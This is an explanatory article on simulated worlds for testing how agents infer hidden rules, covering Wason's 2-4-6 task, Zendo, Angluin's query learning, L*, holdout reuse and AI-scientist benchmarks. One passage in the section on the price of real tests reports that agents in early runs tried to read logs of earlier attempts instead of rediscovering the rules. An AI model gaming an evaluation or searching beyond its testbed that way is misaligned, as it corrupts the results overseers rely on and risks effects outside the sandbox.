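# Simulated environments for testing how agents reason from evidence to hidden rules

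## Background: finding a hidden rule by asking questions

Researchers build simulated worlds, or testbeds, that run on a hidden rule. They use them to measure how well an agent, which can be a person or a program, works out the rule from evidence. The agent decides what to try, sees what happens and eventually commits to an answer. Because the researchers wrote the rule, they can mark that answer right or wrong, which nobody can do for a new theory about the natural world.

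Induction is reasoning from particular cases to a general rule. In the standard example, an ornithologist who has seen only black ravens may conjecture that all ravens are black. This conjecture is a hypothesis, a candidate rule that fits the cases so far but could still be wrong. One white raven would refute it, and no number of black ravens can prove it, because the next might be white. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) compares two ways of dealing with this problem. An inquirer who adopts the generalisation and drops it at the first white raven will end up with the right answer whether or not all ravens are black, but may never be certain that it is right. An inquirer who refuses to go beyond the evidence makes no mistakes, but never answers the question if all ravens are black.

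While the ornithologist observes whatever ravens turn up, an experimenter sets up situations to see what happens, and so must also decide which ones to set up.

### The 2-4-6 task

The psychologist Peter Wason turned that decision into a laboratory task. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960), he told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule and asked them to discover it. The hidden rule was "three numbers in increasing order of magnitude". The students wrote down other triples, each with a reason for choosing it, and after each one the experimenter said whether it followed the rule. When students felt highly confident that they had found the rule, they wrote it down. If they were wrong, the experimenter said so and they continued until they found the rule, gave up or ran out of time after 45 minutes.

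Wason meant this task as a scientific problem in miniature. Writing down a triple corresponds to doing an experiment, and the reply to its result. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) uses the word "oracle" for whatever answers a player's tests. The oracle is the person who replies in Wason's task, reality in the natural sciences, and a program in a simulated world.

Now suppose that a student looks at 2, 4, 6 and thinks "add two each time". Four triples show how that hypothesis can fare.

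| Triple | Does "add two" allow it? | Oracle's reply | Effect on "add two" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 10, 12 | yes | conforms | none, as predicted |
| 1, 3, 5 | yes | conforms | none, as predicted |
| 6, 4, 2 | no | does not conform | none, as predicted |
| 1, 2, 3 | no | conforms | refuted |

Any three numbers that go up by two also go up, so every triple that fits "add two" also fits the hidden rule. A student who tests only triples that fit the hypothesis, such as 100, 102, 104, will be told "conforms" every time and grow more confident in a wrong hypothesis. A reply of "does not conform" doesn't reveal the error by itself either, because some triples, such as 6, 4, 2, fit neither the rule nor the hypothesis. The student can discover the error only by testing a triple that fits the rule but not the hypothesis, and has little reason to do so unless trying to disprove the hypothesis.

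Of the 29 students, six announced the right rule first time, 22 announced a wrong one and one announced nothing. Those who were right first time had tried an average of 8 triples before announcing a rule, compared with 3.68 for the others. The ratio of triples that conflicted with a student's stated reasons to triples that agreed with them averaged 1.79 in the first group and 0.24 in the second.

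One of the records Wason printed shows how hard it can be to move beyond an initial idea. A 19-year-old first-year student tried 8, 10, 12; 14, 16, 18; 20, 22, 24; and 1, 3, 5, then announced "add two". Told that this was wrong, she tried triples such as 1, 50, 99 and announced that the middle number is the mean of the other two. That was also wrong, as were her next two rules, which still described evenly spaced numbers. Her tenth triple, 1, 4, 9, was the first with unequal steps. It fit the rule, which she found after 17 minutes.

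*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 21 of the 29 students eventually found the hidden rule. But 15 of those 21 found it only after the experimenter had rejected a rule they proposed. This is a different kind of help from a reply about a triple, because it judges a whole hypothesis at once. Wason remarked that "in real life there is no authority to pronounce judgement on inferences". If the same students had been studying nature, most of them would presumably have been satisfied with a false law.

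Trying cases that fit one's hypothesis can be good practice, depending on how the hypothesis and the rule overlap, as Klayman and Ha pointed out in 1987. Garavan, Doherty and Mynatt give an example in *When Falsification Fails*: if the hidden rule were "any three numbers less than 10", then 8, 10, 12 would refute "add two". Such cases fail to expose a wrong hypothesis only when it is narrower than the rule, and Wason chose 2, 4, 6 so that it would be. Carruth (2008), in *Assessing impact of instruction treatments on positive test selection in hypothesis testing*, describes how later experimenters reduced this problem by changing the presentation. When Van der Henst, Rossi and Schroyens gave people the impression that a random process had produced the first triple, 55% solved the task, against 24% of those who received it in the usual way. A score on a task like this therefore depends on both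 the reasoner and the opening example, so anyone who builds a testbed has to decide what the opening example will suggest.

### From number triples to simulated worlds

In 1977, Mynatt, Doherty and Tweney replaced number triples with a small simulated research environment. In Carruth's account, participants saw a computer screen with triangles, discs and squares on it, each either bright or dim. They typed an angle to fire a particle across the screen, and it either flew past the shapes or stopped near one of them. Their task was to work out which shapes had an invisible wall around them. The hidden rule was that the dim shapes had walls, but the experimenters had arranged the first two screens to suggest that the triangles had them, and about half of the participants were misled.

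Those participants then looked at ten pairs of further screens and picked from each pair the one that would better test their idea. About 70% of their choices were screens on which they expected to see the idea confirmed. Whether the instructions had told them to confirm the idea, refute it or simply test it made no significant difference. This is weaker evidence of bad reasoning than it looks, because a test chosen to confirm an idea can still refute it. "Triangles stop particles" and "dim shapes stop particles" overlap, but neither contains the other, so a participant who fires at a bright triangle expecting it to stop the particle will see the particle pass through.

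The same group then used a larger "Artificial Universe" with 27 objects spread over nine screens. The few people who readily gave up refuted hypotheses finished further from the laws of motion than they had started. Garavan and colleagues later gave 20 science students a version with 55 objects. The students instructed to consider several hypotheses at once and try to refute them did significantly worse than the rest. In a complex enough world, people seem to need some regularity to hold on to, even a wrong one, before refuting hypotheses helps them.

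Meanwhile the idea had become a parlour game. In Kory Heath's Zendo, one player, the Master, invents a secret rule about arrangements of small coloured pyramids. The game's rules first appeared in July 2001, according to Looney Labs' *Zendo*. Looney Labs' *How to Play* gives "contains one or more green pieces" as an example of a simple rule, and an odd number of pieces pointing at other pieces as an example of a very difficult one. Play goes as follows.

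- The Master builds two arrangements, one that obeys the rule and one that does not, and marks them white and black.
- The other players take turns to build an arrangement of their own, which the Master marks in the same way.
- Before the marking, the builder may have everyone predict the colour. Each correct prediction earns a stone.
- A stone buys one guess at the rule. If the guess is wrong, the Master must build a counterexample, which is an arrangement on which the guess and the secret rule disagree.

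The rule may not refer to anything outside the arrangement, such as its neighbours on the table or the order in which someone built it. The same arrangement therefore always has the same colour, and a player can rely on old results. Zendo also requires players to state the rule, which not every game of this kind does. In Eleusis, the card game that led Heath to look for others like it, players never say the rule aloud. As Heath recalls in *Zendo*, his history of the design, they work out as much of it as they can and use that to score. In the University of Edinburgh's *Zendo demo*, a version for psychology experiments, participants must both use the rule and state it. Each participant sees one group of cones that emits an imaginary radiation, designs seven tests, predicts which of eight new groups will emit it, and then describes the rule in words.

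Language-model agents now face all these kinds of tasks. Each agent is built around a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes agents as working over many turns, calling tools and adapting to the results. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses the term "harness" for the software that runs the model in this loop. The harness passes observations to the model, stores the model's notes and carries out its actions.

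*Numberwang*, an early pilot from December 2024, tested eleven models on ten hidden rules about lists of integers. On average, the models found 11% of the rules. Jhaveri and colleagues ran a close copy of Wason's task on models of roughly the next generation. Without special advice, these models' success rates ranged from 6% to 73%. Bertolazzi and colleagues replaced the numbers with words, because models have very probably seen the 2-4-6 task in their training text. A player might see the names of three vertebrates when the hidden rule is "animals", and so guess too narrow a rule, as in Wason's task. The best of the twelve models tested, GPT-5.2-Chat, won 75% of the games.

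Newer models are tested on harder worlds, including those in *Unsatz*, a collection of 80 simulated worlds with hidden laws. *Unsatz* (2026) reports that GPT 6 Astra solved 48 of the worlds and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, while seven other models solved between 17 and 24. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed one or more laws of physics in their worlds and did not tell the models that there was anything to look for. GPT-6-Astra discovered 16.7% of the changes and eleven other models discovered none. The two sets of worlds differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but much of the gap may well come from the models in the second study first having to notice that there was something to find.

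*Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) also adapts Zendo into a test for agents, with rendered three-dimensional scenes, 28 hidden rules and a limit of 30 scenes per game. The best agents built on general-purpose models won about 36% of their games, while people won 73% of theirs on a subset of six rules. The agents used small models or low reasoning settings, so the gap is little evidence of how the strongest systems of late 2026 would perform.

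### A lamp with ten switches

A much smaller world shows the structure these tasks share. A lamp has ten switches, each either up or down. It lights exactly when two particular switches, say the third and the eighth, are in the same position. The other eight switches do nothing. The agent knows all of this except which two switches matter. In each experiment, it sets all ten switches and looks at the lamp.

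There are ten ways to pick one switch and nine ways to pick another, and this counts every pair twice, so the number of hypotheses is 10 × 9 / 2 = 45. Each experiment has two possible outcomes, lit or dark, so five experiments can produce 2⁵ = 32 different records of results. With 45 pairs and only 32 records, at least one record must be compatible with two or more pairs, and an agent with that record cannot tell them apart. This is true even if the agent chooses each setting based on earlier results. Six experiments allow 64 records, so the agent needs at least six in the worst case, and careless choices can take many more.

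The lamp task is easier than the 2-4-6 task in two respects. First, the list of hypotheses is complete, so an agent that has ruled out 44 pairs knows that the last one is right. An ornithologist can never be that certain of a rule about ravens. Second, no hypothesis is narrower than another, so an agent can discover that its guess is wrong even if it tries only settings that fit the guess. Suppose it wrongly suspects switches two and five and tries only settings in which those two agree. The lamp will still be dark in half of those settings, and each dark lamp refutes the guess.

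Even the lamp example raises three questions that the designer of any such testbed has to settle. The first is what the agent gives up by running a test. Flipping the lamp's switches takes a moment and harms nothing, but Wason asked his students to use as few triples as possible, and a guess in Zendo uses up a stone. The second is how much the agent learns from a successful test. With all ten switches up, the lamp lights whichever pair controls it, so the agent gets the result it may have hoped for but is left with the same 45 hypotheses. The third is how to tell whether the agent has found the rule. One of the agents in *Playing ZendoWorld* predicted the labels of scenes correctly about 81% of the time but stated the right rule in about 16% of its games.

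## What makes a hypothesis test free

A free test does not reduce the agent's budget or score and does no harm outside the testbed, though it may still take computing time. Few tests outside a simulator meet these conditions, and many violate several of them.

| Cost of a test | Example outside a simulator | In a simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A chemist buys reagents for each assay | Gone, apart from the price of computing |
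| Time | A plant breeder waits a season for each harvest | Usually far less |
| Irreversible effects | An engineer loads a beam until it breaks | Gone, if the program can restore an earlier state |
| Limited budget | An astronomer gets three nights on a telescope | Present only if the designer sets a limit |
| Lost score | A shopkeeper who tries a higher price loses sales | Present only if the designer charges for tests |
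| Computing | A physicist processes a detector's output | Remains |

Designers often put limits back on testing, such as the scene limit in *Playing ZendoWorld* or the stones in Zendo. *CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to reconstruct 1,114 hidden Python functions from their inputs and outputs. It limited each agent to 30 input-output examples and two checks of a complete program, citing running time and model fees. Running a short Python function costs almost nothing, but the language model that decides what to try next is expensive, and a simulator doesn't reduce that expense.

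### Experiments and hypothesis checks

In *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988), the computer scientist Dana Angluin worked out how much an agent can learn from different kinds of test. She treated a hidden rule as the set of all cases that obey it. In a membership query, which is an experiment, the agent names one case and the oracle says whether it belongs to the set. In an equivalence query, which is a hypothesis check, the agent proposes a whole set and the oracle says whether it is the same as the hidden one. If it isn't, the oracle also returns a counterexample, as the Master does in Zendo.

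Angluin gives the example of a learner who doesn't know which poker hands beat which. In an experiment, the learner might ask whether a pair of twos beats a pair of jacks and be told no. In a hypothesis check, the learner might propose that the first hand wins whenever it contains two or three cards of equal value. The oracle can refute this with the pair of twos, which should win under the hypothesis but loses, or with a hand that has no pair but wins because its queen outranks the other hand's jack.

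A physicist can test a law of gravity only through experiments, such as timing a falling ball. There is no way to ask whether the law is right everywhere and get back either a yes or a case where it fails. Angluin doubted that even a human expert could reliably answer such questions, called equivalence queries, and described a substitute. The learner draws random cases, compares each with the hypothesis, and treats the hypothesis as correct if none of them conflicts with it. If a hypothesis is wrong about 1% of cases, 300 random cases will miss the error only about 5% of the time. The substitute is much worse at catching rare exceptions. If the hypothesis is wrong about one case in 1,024, 300 random cases will miss the error about 75% of the time.

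A simulator can answer experiments by running its rule, but whether it can also check hypotheses depends on the kind of rule. For machines with a finite number of states, a program can decide whether two descriptions always behave alike. No method can decide this for all programs, as Wei and colleagues point out, so CodeARC uses tools that search for inputs on which the agent's program and the hidden function give different outputs. If a tool finds such an input, the agent sees it and both outputs. If the tools find none, the agent passes, although a difference may still exist.

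### A lock with 1,024 codes

Suppose the ten switches from the lamp example now control a lock, which opens at exactly one of their 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings. Each failed attempt rules out one setting. An unlucky agent needs 1,023 attempts to be sure of the right one, and the average is about 512 if that setting is chosen at random.

Checking hypotheses such as "the code is 0110100111" need not be any faster. Angluin proves this with an oracle that gives the least informative true answers. When the agent proposes a wrong code, the oracle returns that same code as the counterexample, because under the hypothesis it would open the lock, and it doesn't. This rules out only one code, just as a failed experiment does, so even a mixture of experiments and checks can take 1,023 tests.

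But suppose the agent proposes that no code opens the lock. This hypothesis is wrong about only one setting, the correct code, so the oracle has to return that code as the counterexample, and the agent learns from one check what could otherwise take 1,023 experiments.

This trick is a special case of a general strategy that Angluin calls majority vote. For each possible case, the agent predicts whatever most of the remaining hypotheses predict, and it submits all these predictions together as one hypothesis. Any counterexample then rules out at least half of the remaining hypotheses. With the lamp's 45 possible pairs of switches, the agent needs at most five checks, whereas experiments alone take at least six in the worst case. Any given setting leaves the lock shut under 1,023 of the 1,024 hypotheses, so the agent submits the hypothesis that no code opens it. The first counterexample then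 eliminates every hypothesis but one. The strategy is usually impractical for larger problems because the agent has to keep track of every remaining hypothesis.

Opening the lock this way shows that an agent knows how to use the oracle, but not how well it chooses experiments. Scientists have no oracle that could answer the same question about nature. To measure experimentation, a designer can require every hypothesis to name a single code, which rules out "no code opens it", or have the oracle reply only yes or no, without a counterexample.

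Withholding counterexamples can make other problems much harder, though. Consider a lamp with 20 switches arranged in ten pairs. It lights if both switches of any pair are up. It also lights if ten particular switches, one from each pair, are all up, and there are 1,024 ways to choose those ten. Angluin gives a method for finding rules of this kind:

1. The agent starts with the hypothesis that the lamp never lights, and receives a setting that lights it.
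2. It turns the raised switches down one at a time. If the lamp stays lit, it leaves the switch down, and otherwise it puts the switch back up. The switches still up at the end form a group that lights the lamp with nothing to spare.
3. It adds this group to its hypothesis and checks again. Any counterexample leads it to a new group.

This lamp has eleven such groups, so the method takes at most 12 checks and 220 experiments. If the oracle replies only yes or no to a check, no method can guarantee success in fewer than 1,023 tests.

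### Learning a machine with memory

The lock and the lamps respond the same way no matter how often the agent has used them. In many other worlds, the effect of an action depends on earlier actions. The simplest model of such a world is a finite automaton, a machine that has a fixed number of states and moves between them according to its input. In 1987, Angluin published an algorithm called L* that learns any finite automaton from experiments and hypothesis checks. The proof that it works is well established, and *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) provides a computer-checked version.

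Imagine a box with two buttons, A and B, and a lamp. The lamp is on when the number of B presses since the last reset leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 (2, 5, 8 and so on). Button A does nothing. The box needs three states to track this remainder, but the agent knows only that there are two buttons and a lamp. In each experiment, the agent resets the box, presses a sequence of buttons and looks at the lamp.

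L* infers that two sequences of presses lead to different states if the lamp behaves differently when the same further presses follow each. It keeps one list of sequences that reach different states and another of further presses that tell those states apart. The run below follows the version in the University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*.

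1. The agent looks at the lamp after no presses, after A and after B. It is off each time. A box with a single state would explain this, so the agent's first hypothesis is that the lamp never lights. This has taken three experiments.
2. The agent checks the hypothesis and receives the counterexample BB, which lights the lamp.
3. The agent looks for the step at which the hypothesis went wrong. If the first B had left the box in its starting state, the second B would have had the same effect as the first. It didn't, so the box has a second state, which the agent can recognise by pressing B once more. The agent already has the results it needs for this step.
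4. The agent now finds out where each button leads from the two known states. It looks at the lamp immediately and again after one more B. The sequences AB, BA, BAB and BBB are new, so this takes four experiments. Button A turns out to change nothing. After BB the lamp is already on, which is true of neither known state, so the agent has found a third.
5. Three more experiments, BBA, BBAB and BBBB, show where the buttons lead from the third state. A leaves the box there, and B takes it back to the start.
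6. The agent submits a machine with these three states, and the oracle confirms that it is right.

| Presses since reset | Lamp now | Lamp after one more B | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | off | off | first |
| B | off | on | second |
| BB | on | off | third |
| BBB | off | off | first again |

The whole run takes ten experiments and two hypothesis checks. The Oxford notes also show that, for a machine with *m* states and *k* buttons, and counterexamples no longer than *n* presses, L* makes at most *m* checks and *m*²(1 + *k*) + *m* log₂ *n* experiments. For the three-state box, the limits are three checks and 30 experiments. For a machine with 100 states, two buttons and counterexamples of up to 128 presses, they are 100 checks and 30,700 experiments. *Componentwise Automata Learning for System Integration (Extended Version)* (2025) gives a limit that grows in the same way. A person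 would find so many experiments tedious, but a simulator can run them quickly.

L* needs both experiments and hypothesis checks. A machine can work like the lock, with a lamp that lights only after one particular sequence of presses. Ron and Rubinfeld (1997) explain in *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time* that, on such machines, the number of steps needed by any method that uses only experiments can grow exponentially with the length of that sequence. They also cite a later proof by Angluin that hypothesis checks alone are not enough to learn automata efficiently.

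Experiments are enough if the agent knows that no state is hard to reach. Ron and Rubinfeld measure how hard states are to reach by a machine's cover time, the number of random presses that gives at least an even chance of visiting every state from any starting state. When the cover time is short, their learner begins with a long random sequence of presses, which is likely to visit every state, and uses that sequence to plan its experiments. But the learner needs an upper bound on the cover time in advance. Without one, it can't efficiently distinguish a machine with a long secret code from one whose lamp never lights.

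### Worlds without a reset

Every experiment in the run of L* began by resetting the box. Without a reset, each experiment starts in whatever state the last one left the box. If the agent presses B and the lamp stays off, the result is hard to interpret, because the agent may not know which state the box was in.

Rivest and Schapire (1989) used homing sequences to get around this in *Inference of Finite Automata Using Homing Sequences*. A homing sequence is a series of actions whose observed results reveal which state the machine ends up in. For the three-state box, pressing B twice and noting the lamp after each press is enough.

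| State before | Lamp after first B | Lamp after second B | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | off | on | third |
| second | on | off | first |
| third | off | off | second |

Whenever the agent sees "off, on", it knows that it is in the same state as the last time it saw "off, on", though unlike with a reset, it can't choose which state that is. It can therefore keep a separate set of notes for each pair of results, and run L* within each set as if the homing sequence were a reset.

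An agent facing an unknown machine doesn't know a homing sequence at the start. Rivest and Schapire's learner works one out as it learns, using counterexamples from an oracle to correct its mistakes. It succeeds with any chosen probability below 1, and its running time grows moderately with the size of the machine and the length of the counterexamples. Ron and Rubinfeld's learner needs no counterexamples, but again is efficient only on machines with a short cover time.

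Noise makes the lack of a reset more serious. If the lamp sometimes shows the wrong result, an agent with a reset can repeat the same presses many times and go by the majority. Without a reset, an agent can misread its homing sequence and attribute the next results to the wrong state. Ron and Rubinfeld found a way to handle this too, but their algorithm is more complicated.

No technique can undo an irreversible step. If pressing A five times burned out the box's lamp, an agent that did so could never study the working box again. Ron and Rubinfeld therefore ask only that their learner predict what will happen from its current state. A designer can avoid the problem by letting the agent save the state of the world and return to it. This may be the most valuable thing a simulator offers, because experimenters in the real world can rarely return to exactly the same starting point.

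### Rules that stay hard to find

Even with free tests, an agent has to work out which rule fits the results. *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (Kearns and Valiant, 1994) proved that for some rules this calculation is as hard as breaking well-known codes.

The argument starts from public-key cryptography. Alice publishes a procedure that anyone can use to encrypt a message to her, but only she knows the short secret that makes decryption easy. An eavesdropper can encrypt as many messages as she likes, and each encrypted message paired with its original is an example of the decryption rule. If she could learn the rule from these examples in a reasonable time, she could read messages sent to Alice. The rule is short and she can make as many examples as she needs, so if the code is secure, the obstacle must be the amount of computing needed to find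 the rule from the examples.

Kearns and Valiant showed that even finite automata and simple logical formulas can express rules this hard. An efficient method for learning either from random examples would break RSA, a widely used encryption system. This holds whatever form the learner's hypothesis takes, and even if the learner predicts only slightly better than chance. The result assumes that RSA and related problems are hard, which nobody has proved.

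L* can still learn finite automata efficiently because it chooses its own experiments. If an approximate answer is enough, it doesn't need an oracle that knows the rule, because Angluin's substitute checks each hypothesis on random cases instead. For this class of rules, being able to choose experiments can make a probably intractable problem manageable.

Lu (2023), in *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?*, asks which rules a learner could find with unlimited computing time. In Lu's version of the problem, the learner sees cases one at a time, predicts whether each obeys the rule, and is then told the answer. Inference succeeds if the learner makes only a finite number of errors, however long the sequence continues.

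If the hypotheses can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the learner can always predict with the lowest-numbered hypothesis that fits all the evidence so far. If the true rule is number 50, the learner makes at most 49 errors, because each error eliminates at least one of the 49 earlier hypotheses. This method covers every rule that a computer program can express, since programs can be listed in order of length.

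Lu proved that numbering the individual hypotheses is sufficient but not necessary. They need only be divisible into a numbered list of groups, each with a fixed limit on the errors a learner would make if the true rule were in that group. This condition is also necessary. For example, if a lock's code could be any real number, there are too many possible codes to list, but a learner that predicts "shut" until the lock opens makes at most one error, because the opening reveals the code. By contrast, no method can guarantee a finite number of errors if the rule could be any infinite sequence of heads and tails. For every method of predicting the next toss, some sequence contradicts all of its predictions.

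A learner that succeeds in Lu's sense may still never know that it has made its last error, just as an ornithologist who has seen only black ravens can't be sure that all ravens are black. An exact check of the learner's hypothesis would remove that doubt.

### Checking a hypothesis against recorded data

An agent can also test a new hypothesis against results it has already collected. This requires no new experiment and no oracle that knows the rule, so scientists can do it too. Some agents do it by replaying their past moves in a model of the world they have written.

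If the results contain no errors, a single conflict refutes the hypothesis for good. A pass may mean much less, because the agent probably devised the hypothesis to fit those results. This misled the student in Wason's task who kept trying evenly spaced triples.

If the results are noisy, a wrong hypothesis can also pass by luck, and an agent that tests enough of them will eventually find one that does. Suppose each wrong hypothesis has a 5% chance of passing. The chance that 20 independent ones all fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015), a blog post on this problem, refers to a cartoon in which scientists test one colour of jelly bean after another until one seems to be linked to acne.

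An agent that lists its 20 hypotheses in advance can correct for this by setting a stricter standard. If each wrong hypothesis has only a 0.25% chance of passing, the chance that any of the 20 passes falls to just under 5%. But agents, like scientists, usually choose their next hypothesis after seeing how the last one did. Ten "pass" or "fail" replies can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different sequences, and each sequence could lead the agent to a different eleventh hypothesis. A simple guarantee has to cover all 1,024 possible hypotheses, even though the agent will test only one of them. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses this kind of counting to show why short replies are safer than detailed ones.

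The usual precaution is to set part of the data aside as a holdout, develop a hypothesis on the rest and then test it on the holdout. This works once, but if the result influences the next hypothesis, the holdout is no longer independent of that hypothesis. *The reusable holdout*, a 2015 paper in *Science* by the same researchers (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues), demonstrates the problem with artificial data. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random measurements and a label chosen by a simulated coin toss, and set half of the records aside as the holdout. Nothing in the data could predict the labels, so no method could be right more than 50% of the time on new records. They then picked the 500 measurements that seemed most closely related to the labels, keeping only those that showed a matching relationship in the holdout, and combined them into a single predictor. This predictor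 appeared to be right more than 63% of the time on the same holdout.

Their remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which controls the analyst's access to the holdout. For each hypothesis, it compares the average result on the main data with the average on the holdout. If the two are close, it reports the figure from the main data, which the analyst already had. If they differ by more than a threshold, it reports the holdout figure with a little random noise added. It also adds noise to the threshold. The analyst therefore learns whether a result generalizes, but very little about the particular records in the holdout. With Thresholdout, the false 63% disappeared. In a second experiment, in which 20 of the measurements were related to the labels, the analyst still found a good predictor.

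Thresholdout's guarantee lasts only until the number of hypotheses that fail on the holdout reaches roughly the square of the number of holdout records, or until the total number of questions becomes exponentially large. The guarantee also assumes that the records are independent random draws from a single source. An agent's notes on its experiments don't meet that condition when it chooses each experiment in response to the last.

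An agent in a simulator can often use a simpler remedy, which is to collect fresh data for each new hypothesis. Dwork and colleagues describe this as the only safe approach known before theirs, and as too expensive for most researchers. When experiments are free, the agent can settle on a hypothesis and then run new experiments to test it. If the designer has limited the number of experiments, the agent has to save some for this test.

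## The argument for simulated worlds, premise by premise

Free tests are only part of the case for studying agents in simulated worlds instead of laboratories. The full argument has five premises:

1. Real tests are slow, costly and sometimes harmful.
2. Reality has no answer key, so a wrong conclusion may go unnoticed.
3. A simulator can run the experiments that the agent skipped and so show where its reasoning failed.
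4. An agent can't recall a rule that somebody invented for the test.
5. Skill shown in simulation carries over to real inquiry.

Premises 1 to 4 support the claim that a simulated world can measure how well an agent reasons from evidence to a hidden rule. People who want agents to do science care about that measurement only if the skill also works outside the simulator. The premise that it does has the least evidence.

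### The price of real tests

Jansen, Côté and colleagues (2024) built DiscoveryWorld to test whether agents could carry out a whole investigation, from forming hypotheses to acting on the results. They used a simulated world because real experiments would often have been too expensive or not feasible. They also feared that people who develop an agent for one real laboratory would concentrate on the details of that laboratory's tasks and neglect general skills. DiscoveryWorld is a text-based grid of 32 by 32 squares in which an agent picks up objects, uses instruments and talks to other characters. It offers 120 tasks on eight topics, such as dating ancient artefacts and finding out why colonists on another planet fall ill.

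Testing an agent takes many more experiments than a single investigation does. Researchers have to repeat the investigation to separate skill from luck, and do the same for each agent they compare. In *Autonomous Science Bench*, Wen and Liu (2026) gave ten agents six research tasks and three attempts at each. Each agent ordered 922 measurements in one pass through the six tasks, so the whole comparison needed 27,660. A laboratory would have had to make every one of these measurements, but Wen and Liu's software looked most of them up in published data.

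Simulations allow experiments that would be too dangerous in the real world. An agent can look for the lethal dose of a drug by overdosing simulated patients, which a doctor can't do with real ones. But the simulation protects people only as long as the agent stays inside it. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes early runs in which agents could see the logs of previous attempts. Some agents tried to read the logs instead of rediscovering the rules, so Rowstron and Chadha isolated each run. The agents' behavior harmed only the measurement, but an agent that searches its surroundings for anything useful might also find something that matters outside the testbed.

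### Answers that researchers can mark

Someone who draws a wrong conclusion from real experiments may never find out. Rowstron and Chadha, of the British research funding agency ARIA, simulated a common way this happens. Their agent had to mix 40 ingredients into the best possible material, and each experiment returned slightly inaccurate readings of properties such as hardness. A poor mixture could look excellent because of one lucky reading. In a laboratory, the error would go unnoticed until somebody repeated the measurement, but the simulator based the final score on the mixture's true quality.

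An answer key also makes it possible to score success and understanding separately. In one DiscoveryWorld task, the agent has to activate a reactor by tuning its crystals to the right frequency. The hidden rule is that the frequency equals 96 times the reading of a density meter, plus 102. The agent gets one score for activating the reactor, another for useful steps along the way, and a third for its explanation. The explanation earns one point for stating that the frequency depends on the density reading and another for giving the formula.

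Jansen and colleagues recruited 11 people with master's degrees or doctorates in the natural sciences to try the normal and hardest versions of the tasks. On average they completed 66% of the tasks but earned 55% of the marks for explanation. Some of those who got stuck tried every possible crystal frequency until one worked, which in a real reactor room would have looked the same as working out the rule. The agents of the time, all built on GPT-4o, did much worse, though their scores are now mainly of historical interest. The best of them completed 38% of the easy tasks and 18% of the hardest. A different agent was the best at explaining, and it earned 8% of the explanation marks on the hardest tasks.

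The premise that reality has no answer key needs some qualification. People often discover that a theory is false when they try to build on it, though this may take years or never happen. Having an answer key also doesn't make marking automatic. Jansen and colleagues used language models to judge whether an agent's written explanation matched the hidden rule, as did Rowstron and Chadha.

### Finding where the reasoning failed

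An agent can answer wrongly because it had too little evidence or because it misread good evidence. Someone who knows the hidden rule and has a record of the agent's experiments can tell which happened.

Suppose an agent runs two experiments on the lamp with ten switches, which lights when the third and eighth are in the same position. It raises switches 1 to 5 in the first experiment and switches 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7 in the second, with the rest down each time. The lamp stays dark both times. Of the 45 possible pairs, 13 fit these results. If the agent now answers "three and nine", its answer fits both results, but it has stopped experimenting too early. The researcher can run an experiment the agent skipped, with switches 3 and 8 up and switch 9 down. The lamp lights, which refutes the answer. If the agent instead answers "one and two", it has misread its evidence, because those switches were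 both up in the first experiment and the lamp stayed dark.

Lorup (2026), in *Openhagen Worlds*, applies the same idea to whole classes of task. For some classes, a program runs all the experiments an agent is allowed, in a fixed order, and passes the results to a reference solver, a script that reasons near-optimally. On tasks about telling rival mechanisms apart, it solves 98% to 100% of the easier set. The fixed experiments supply enough evidence for these tasks, so an agent that fails has most likely analysed it badly. On tasks about finding a rule for number triples, much like Wason's, the solver succeeds 2% to 28% of the time. An agent can succeed on those only if it also chooses its experiments well.

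ARIA's agent, Albert, makes failures easier to locate by dividing the work into roles, each played by a language model. After an initial exploration, a Theorist proposes several hypotheses, a Director chooses one to test and a Technician runs the experiment. A Chronicler condenses old records when they grow too long. Rowstron and Chadha can often tell from the logs whether a run failed because of bad hypotheses, poorly chosen experiments, careless execution or lost notes. A real laboratory could keep equally good logs, but researchers could rarely return it to its state just before a mistake, as they can with a simulation.

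Researchers can also give an agent the same world again to see how much luck affects the result. In *Unsatz*, the collection of 80 worlds, a repeat attempt by GPT 6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 had the same outcome as the first in 78% of worlds. A single success or failure is therefore weak evidence of an agent's ability, but a total over 80 worlds is much steadier. Agents built on DeepSeek and Kimi solved only about a third as many worlds as Astra, although they used about 90% of their budgets, close to Astra's 93%, so unused budget does not explain the gap.

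### Rules that nobody has published

Language models are trained on a great deal of scientific text, so a correct answer about the real world may come from memory. To test the common claim that such models can find only simple variations on rules in their training text, Rowstron and Chadha built five simulated worlds, based on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each world had about five rules unlike those on Earth, and Albert investigated it with three to six simulated instruments for up to 24 hours. Rowstron and Chadha have withheld the rules to keep them out of future models' training text.

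Results varied widely between worlds. With GPT-5.5, Albert found all five chemistry rules and all but one of the causal relationships. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found every causal relationship but only two of the chemistry rules. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics, and some rules in those worlds were never found by any model ARIA tried. Still, scores had risen sharply over the previous six months, and both models now have stronger successors.

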